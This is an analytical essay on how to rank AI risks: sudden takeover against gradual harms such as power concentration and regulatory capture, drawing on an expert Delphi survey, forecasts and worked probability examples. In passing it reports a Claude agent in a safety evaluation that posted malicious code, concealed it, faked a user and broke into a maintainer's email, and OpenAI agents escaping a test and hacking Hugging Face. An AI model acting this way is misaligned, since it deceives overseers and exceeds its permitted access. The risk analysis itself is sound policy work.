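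Besides probability and severity, a ranking of risks should reflect reversibility, because a society can recover from a bad law but not from extinction. It should also reflect timing, because a remedy that takes ten years comes too late for a danger that arrives in three. Finally, it should reflect how much extra effort would reduce each risk. Suppose a disastrous cyberattack has a 20% chance of happening, an unbreakable monopoly has a 5% chance, and both would do equal harm. If $100 million would reduce the chance of the attack to 19.8% or the chance of the monopoly to 4.5%, the money would do more good against the monopoly, even though the attack is four times as likely.

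A list of AI risks can also mix events with causes. Kasirzadeh points out that people use the word "risk" for an unwanted event, its cause, its probability, and its probability multiplied by its consequences. An AI takeover is an event, while regulatory capture is both bad in itself and a cause of other events, so ranking the two can be like ranking drunk driving against car crashes.

### What 272 experts expected

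*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey that asked 272 experts from 37 countries to rate 24 AI risks. The survey used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and then answer again. The three rounds took place in September, October and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them.

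Experts rated only the risks they knew about. For each one, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the five years to September 2030. They did this once assuming business as usual and once assuming that governments and companies made "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce the risks. A catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or comparable damage to rights and institutions, such as a global collapse of democracy.

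| Risk | Experts in the field | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual (95% interval) | With mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 80 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 68 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |

"Dangerous capabilities" covers AI systems that could cause mass harm through abilities such as deception or hacking, whether because of misuse, an accident or the system's own aims. "Power centralisation" means that the owners and users of powerful AI gain power and resources at others' expense. "Competitive dynamics" means that developers or states release unsafe systems because they are racing each other, a risk close to incentive drift.

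Under business as usual, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. Five stayed above 10% even with mitigation: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, power centralisation, environmental harm (12%), and inequality and unemployment (11%). The experts estimated that mitigation would cut the chance of catastrophe from competitive dynamics by more than half, but from power centralisation by only about two-fifths. One expert called power centralisation "perhaps the most stubbornly persistent risk", because the companies that develop AI are often the best placed to capture its benefits. The researchers left the mitigation scenario vague, so each expert could imagine different policies. They also didn't ask which policies would work or what those policies would cost.

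The intervals overlap too much for the study to rank these four risks. They also show only how much the averages might vary with a different sample of experts, not whether the experts are right.

The threshold for a catastrophe is also low, at a loss of $100 billion, or about 0.1% of the world's yearly output. Saeri and colleagues first set it at $10 billion but raised it because some of the risks already do more than $10 billion of damage every year. A 21% chance of a $100 billion loss is very different from a 21% chance of extinction. Forecasting tournaments that defined a catastrophe as 800 million deaths produced probability estimates between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030.

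The scale may instead understate the harm from power centralisation. A permanent worldwide dictatorship and a $100 billion loss both count as catastrophes. Saeri and colleagues concede that such a dictatorship might belong with 100 million deaths rather than one million. Two risks with the same percentage could therefore do enormously different amounts of harm.

The categories also overlap. A biological weapon that a terrorist designs with AI fits both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks", and the terrorist might have had access to the model because developers were racing. Adding up the 24 percentages therefore wouldn't give the chance that at least one catastrophe would happen, and the researchers didn't estimate that chance.

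People who study a risk may worry about it more than others do, and specialists tend to give extreme events higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. One question partly avoids the first problem because it let all the experts choose their three greatest concerns from the full list. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8%, power centralisation second with 23.5%, and dangerous capabilities tied for fourth with 21.6%. Power centralisation therefore doesn't rank high only because its own specialists worry about it.

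The experts gave their answers before the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, the AI industry's midterm campaign and the escape of OpenAI's agents from a test. Their answers also cover only five years, which excludes slower harm. An expert certain that people would lose all influence by 2040 could still have put the chance of catastrophe by 2030 at zero. Saeri and colleagues add that experts may find it easier to imagine how a security failure becomes a catastrophe than how a gradual social change does. Still, the study is good evidence that concern about concentrated power extends beyond economists and is common among people who work on AI risk.

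### Gradual processes as causes of other risks

Gradual processes can also matter because they make sudden catastrophes more likely. Suppose a sudden AI catastrophe has a 5% chance of happening if a country has good safety rules and a 15% chance if it doesn't. If g is the chance that it has good rules, then

total chance = g × 5% + (1 − g) × 15%

If g is 60%, the total is 3% + 6% = 9%. If AI companies capture the regulator and g falls to 30%, the total is 1.5% + 10.5% = 12%. Capture has added 3 percentage points to the risk of a sudden catastrophe.

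Those 3 points are already part of the 12%, so someone who listed "sudden catastrophe, 12%" and "regulatory capture, 3%" and added them would get 15%, which is too high. Of a hundred imaginary countries with captured regulators, 12 would suffer a sudden catastrophe, including three that would have avoided it if their regulators had stayed independent. Capture would need a separate entry only for the harm it does without a sudden catastrophe, such as helping a small group to rule permanently.

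The benefits of remedies can overlap in the same way. Suppose technical research could cut the risk under bad rules from 15% to 12%. If companies have captured the regulator, research alone lowers the total risk from 12% to 9.9%, a reduction of 2.1 points, and preventing the capture alone lowers it by 3 points. Doing both lowers it to 7.8%, a reduction of 4.2 points instead of 5.1, because each remedy leaves less risk for the other to prevent. A charity for safety research and a charity against lobbying could each report its own benefit correctly, but a donor who added the two figures would overstate the combined benefit.

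All these numbers are invented, and the result depends on how much the rules help. If good rules lowered the risk only from 15% to 13%, capture would add 0.6 percentage points instead of 3. The Delphi study allows a rough check. For dangerous capabilities, its experts expected mitigation to lower the chance of catastrophe by 9.5 points, from 21.5% to 12%. If capture cut the chance of mitigation from 60% to 30%, it would add about 2.9 points, although the catastrophe in question is milder than extinction. The fall from 60% to 30% is harder to defend, because no lobbying success by AI companies up to late 2026 shows an effect that large.

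Incentive drift, which may happen alongside regulatory capture, can also raise the risk of a sudden catastrophe. For nearly every risk, the Delphi experts gave the most responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments. Saeri and colleagues warn that competition makes caution expensive for developers and tempts them to press governments for weaker rules. If so, the two groups meant to prevent disasters could fail at the same time.

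### The case for putting sudden risks first

Paul Christiano described a slow loss of control in *What failure looks like* in 2019, but by November 2026 he was warning of a fast one. According to *Driverless* (Wells, 2026), he said in lectures in Toronto that there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, and that it was "something like a coin flip" if development continued as fast as possible. He meant a takeover in which AI systems would be in charge and even a president who wanted to stop them would be as powerless as a private citizen trying to stop the US military.

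A week later, in Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano said the risk over the next year was more like 10% than 1%. He put the chance of superintelligence within a year at perhaps one in three if developers didn't slow down. Reed reports that Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the research organisation Resolution, expects superintelligence could arrive within two to three years. Irving thinks the companies' plans for controlling it might work, but that they lack compelling evidence.

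Part of Christiano's evidence is how AI agents already behave. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) describes an example from a safety evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute. To complete a task, a Claude agent posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software. When the software's maintainer got in the way, the agent hid what it had done, created a fake user to vouch for the code and broke into the maintainer's email.

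If the danger is this close, many remedies for gradual harms would come too late. The US government sued Google over its search monopoly in October 2020, and a judge didn't rule that Google had broken the law until August 2024. A similar case against a cloud company might still be in court when Christiano's three years ended. Reversibility is another reason to rank takeover above gradual harms. The United States took about four decades to curb its industrial trusts, but it could take that long because voters and courts kept their power throughout. After a takeover, nobody would have the power to begin such reforms, so preventing one also preserves the chance to fix other harms.

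Christiano's percentages are one person's judgement. He is unusually well informed, since he used to lead alignment research at OpenAI and recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. But Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* that he was speaking as a private citizen. We will learn little over the next year about whether he is right, because someone who puts the risk at 10% and someone who puts it at 1% both expect no takeover by November 2027. His superintelligence forecast will be easier to check.

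His proposed remedy also depends on companies and governments that still work well. He wants developers to stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect them from theft, which could take six to 12 months. He admits that few people share this view. He thinks a pause would be reasonably likely if everyone at OpenAI and Anthropic agreed on it, and he hopes that governments will slow development, which a captured government would be less likely to do. Capture therefore still matters if timelines are short, but who influences the next Congress would matter much more than who owns most of the world's capital in 2040.

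### The case for putting gradual processes first

An AI takeover may never happen, but companies are already lobbying, government agencies are already building AI into their work, and developers have already loosened their safety promises. Delay can also let gradual harms become more locked in and harder to undo. The officials and engineers who would have to stop a sudden catastrophe work inside the institutions that these gradual processes weaken. Even a clear warning from researchers won't help much if those officials and engineers can't act on it.

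That last argument is the most persuasive, provided there is enough time for institutions to change. It is a weaker argument that a process is already under way, because the process may still be doing little damage. The available data don't establish that AI has lowered the labour share, and Congress repeatedly failed to override state AI laws despite the industry's money.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, also put gradual harms first, in their case because they expect AI to change society slowly. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI with electricity and the internet, which transformed society but took people and organisations a long time to rearrange their work around. In slides of the same title, Narayanan expects AI's transformative effects to unfold over decades and says of catastrophic risks,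 "We have work to do but we're on track."

If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, society will have time to respond to dangerous uses of AI as they appear. Catastrophes would then deserve less attention than the harms that history suggests any powerful technology might bring, such as inequality, job losses and concentrated power. They would manage catastrophic risk mainly through resilience, society's ability to absorb and recover from many kinds of shock. They also warn that drastic measures against catastrophe, such as restricting advanced AI to a few developers, could worsen harms like inequality.

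Their position has developed since then. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, accept that advanced AI is transformative and call resilience "the most neglected component" of society's defences. They still expect AI's effects to be limited more by how fast people and organisations change than by how fast the technology improves. But Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, says that the framework holds "unless and until" there is some discontinuity, such as AI that repeatedly builds better AI. Christiano expects something close to this, so much of their disagreement with him about priorities is about whether such a discontinuity will come soon.

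*AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, objects that gradual early effects don't show that AI will remain like earlier technologies. The evidence from 2026 supports each side on a different point. In McKinsey's survey, the share of companies reporting any effect of AI on profit had not grown, as Narayanan and Kapoor would predict. But slow organisations don't delay every danger. The OpenAI agents that hacked into Hugging Face could do so without other organisations changing how they work. The comparison with electricity is therefore a better guide to jobs and profits than to accidents and attacks.

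### Does talk of extinction crowd out present harms?

In June 2023 *Nature* published an editorial headlined "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar*, a paper on how people discuss extreme risks in public, quotes the editorial's claim that "fearmongering narratives" about existential risk are not constructive. If extinction talk draws attention away from gradual harms, people who care about those harms have a reason to oppose it even if the warnings are reasonable.

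Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this claim in three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five news headlines about AI as an existential threat. Others read headlines about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits. A control group read no headlines. Everyone then rated the dangers of AI.

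In the first and third experiments, the extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They didn't consistently lower concern about immediate harms, and in the first experiment they raised ratings of AI's capability to cause such harms by 0.18 points. The only result that suggests distraction came from the second experiment, where participants who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. That difference narrowly missed statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests, and there was no such drop in the third and largest experiment. Participants thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

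This is strong evidence against the idea that a few alarming headlines make people forget about bias or job losses. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* goes too far, though, in treating the result as settling the question. People can worry about two things at once, but a parliamentary committee has time for a limited number of hearings, so hearings on one risk can displace hearings on another. The experiments also measured the effect of reading a few headlines once, not the effect of years of news coverage. To find out whether talk of extinction displaces other work, researchers would have to study hearings, grants and legislation.

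Gradual harms may be the better subject for getting the public involved. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that warnings of extinction have not produced lasting public action. They tested messages on 1,063 people and concluded that messages about jobs, relationships or mental health raise concern more. The votes against data centres in November 2026 fit this pattern, since voters acted on effects they could see near their homes. But the harms that move voters most aren't necessarily the most dangerous. Campaigners could also use concern about jobs to build support for rules that reduce both gradual and catastrophic risks, such as independent testing.

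Companies' priorities may influence research more than talk of extinction does. In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) searched the titles and abstracts of papers from leading AI conferences. Of about 18,000 papers in 2025, more than 2,000 concerned AI safety, but only ten dealt with threats to people's thinking or mental health. They found no papers on deskilling, the loss of abilities that people stop using, and only two on addiction to AI. Technical documents from seven leading developers had a similar gap.

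Chalkidis and Søgaard suggest five reasons. The law requires companies to deal with some harms, customers avoid products that offend or mislead them, some harms are easier to identify than others, and researchers prefer problems where they can make quick progress. The fifth is that industry sets the direction of research and universities follow, because companies have the money, compute and many of the best researchers. Chalkidis and Søgaard admit that the list relies heavily on their own perception.

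Chalkidis and Søgaard's count establishes a gap at technical conferences, but not that companies caused it. A search of those conferences would also miss work published elsewhere, such as the Polish study of colonoscopies. The count doesn't cover research on inequality or market power because they left out socioeconomic risks. A better test of industry influence would compare the topics academics chose before and after they received company funding.

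The gap in research still matters for a ranking because it may be a good guide to where extra effort would help. If companies' priorities do shape research, though, the number of papers about a risk is a poor measure of how serious it is. Ten more papers on AI safety in general would add less than 1% to the year's total, while ten more on threats to thinking and mental health would double the number on that subject. The first researchers to study a subject can often answer easy and important questions that nobody has asked yet.

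### Which assumptions reverse the order?

Kasirzadeh questions the division between existential and social risks, on which many rankings depend. Geoffrey Hinton drew this division in 2023 when he said his concerns about AI differed from those of the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru, which he did not consider "existentially serious". But if social harms can build up until a shock causes collapse, as Kasirzadeh argues, some of the harms Gebru studies could contribute to the outcome Hinton fears.

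This is a good reason to reject a single ranking of risks. Gradual and sudden risks share causes, such as competition between developers, and remedies, such as independent evaluators. But a funder with a limited budget still has to choose what to fund. It therefore makes more sense to rank actions than risks, and to count all the harms each action would prevent.

Suppose the funder can spend $100 million on either technical safety research or protecting regulators from capture. As in the earlier example, companies have already captured the regulator, so the chance of a sudden catastrophe is 12%. There is a separate 4% chance that people will permanently lose their influence without a sudden catastrophe. Research would cut the 12% risk by a hundredth, or 0.12 percentage points. Protecting regulators would raise the chance of good rules from 30% to 31%, which would lower the risk of sudden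 catastrophe by 0.10 points. It would also cut the 4% risk by a fiftieth, or another 0.08 points. The table shows how changing each assumption on its own affects the comparison.

| Assumption | Points saved by research | Points saved by protecting regulators |
|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| A catastrophe would come before the rules could change | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| People could win back half of any influence they lost | 0.12 | 0.14 |
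| Good rules lower the risk from 15% only to 10% | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| Research works twice as well | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| Sudden catastrophes are a quarter as likely | 0.03 | 0.11 |

The second row resembles Christiano's view of the timing, and the last resembles Narayanan and Kapoor's view of the danger. Someone who isn't sure about timing can combine the first two rows. With these numbers, protecting regulators remains the better choice unless there is more than a 60% chance that a catastrophe would come before the rules could change. Treating gradual harms as reversible changes the order only if people could win back more than three-quarters of their lost influence. That is because protecting regulators also helps prevent sudden catastrophes, a benefit that a simple ranking of risks leaves out.

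The limits depend on the starting numbers, and nobody knows the true values of those numbers. But the table shows how two people who agree on how bad a takeover would be can still rank these actions differently, because they disagree about how quickly Congress can act or how much safety research $100 million would buy.

The table also treats each choice as all or nothing, but funders can split their money. The first $10 million a funder spends on a neglected problem usually achieves more than the tenth $10 million, so dividing the money makes sense unless one option is far better. Some actions also do well under most of these assumptions. Independent evaluators inside AI companies could start within months, as they already have at Anthropic. They might notice a dangerous model before its release, and they could tell regulators things that only the developers know. Breaking up a cloud company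 would take years, so it is worth much more to someone who agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor than to someone who agrees with Christiano.
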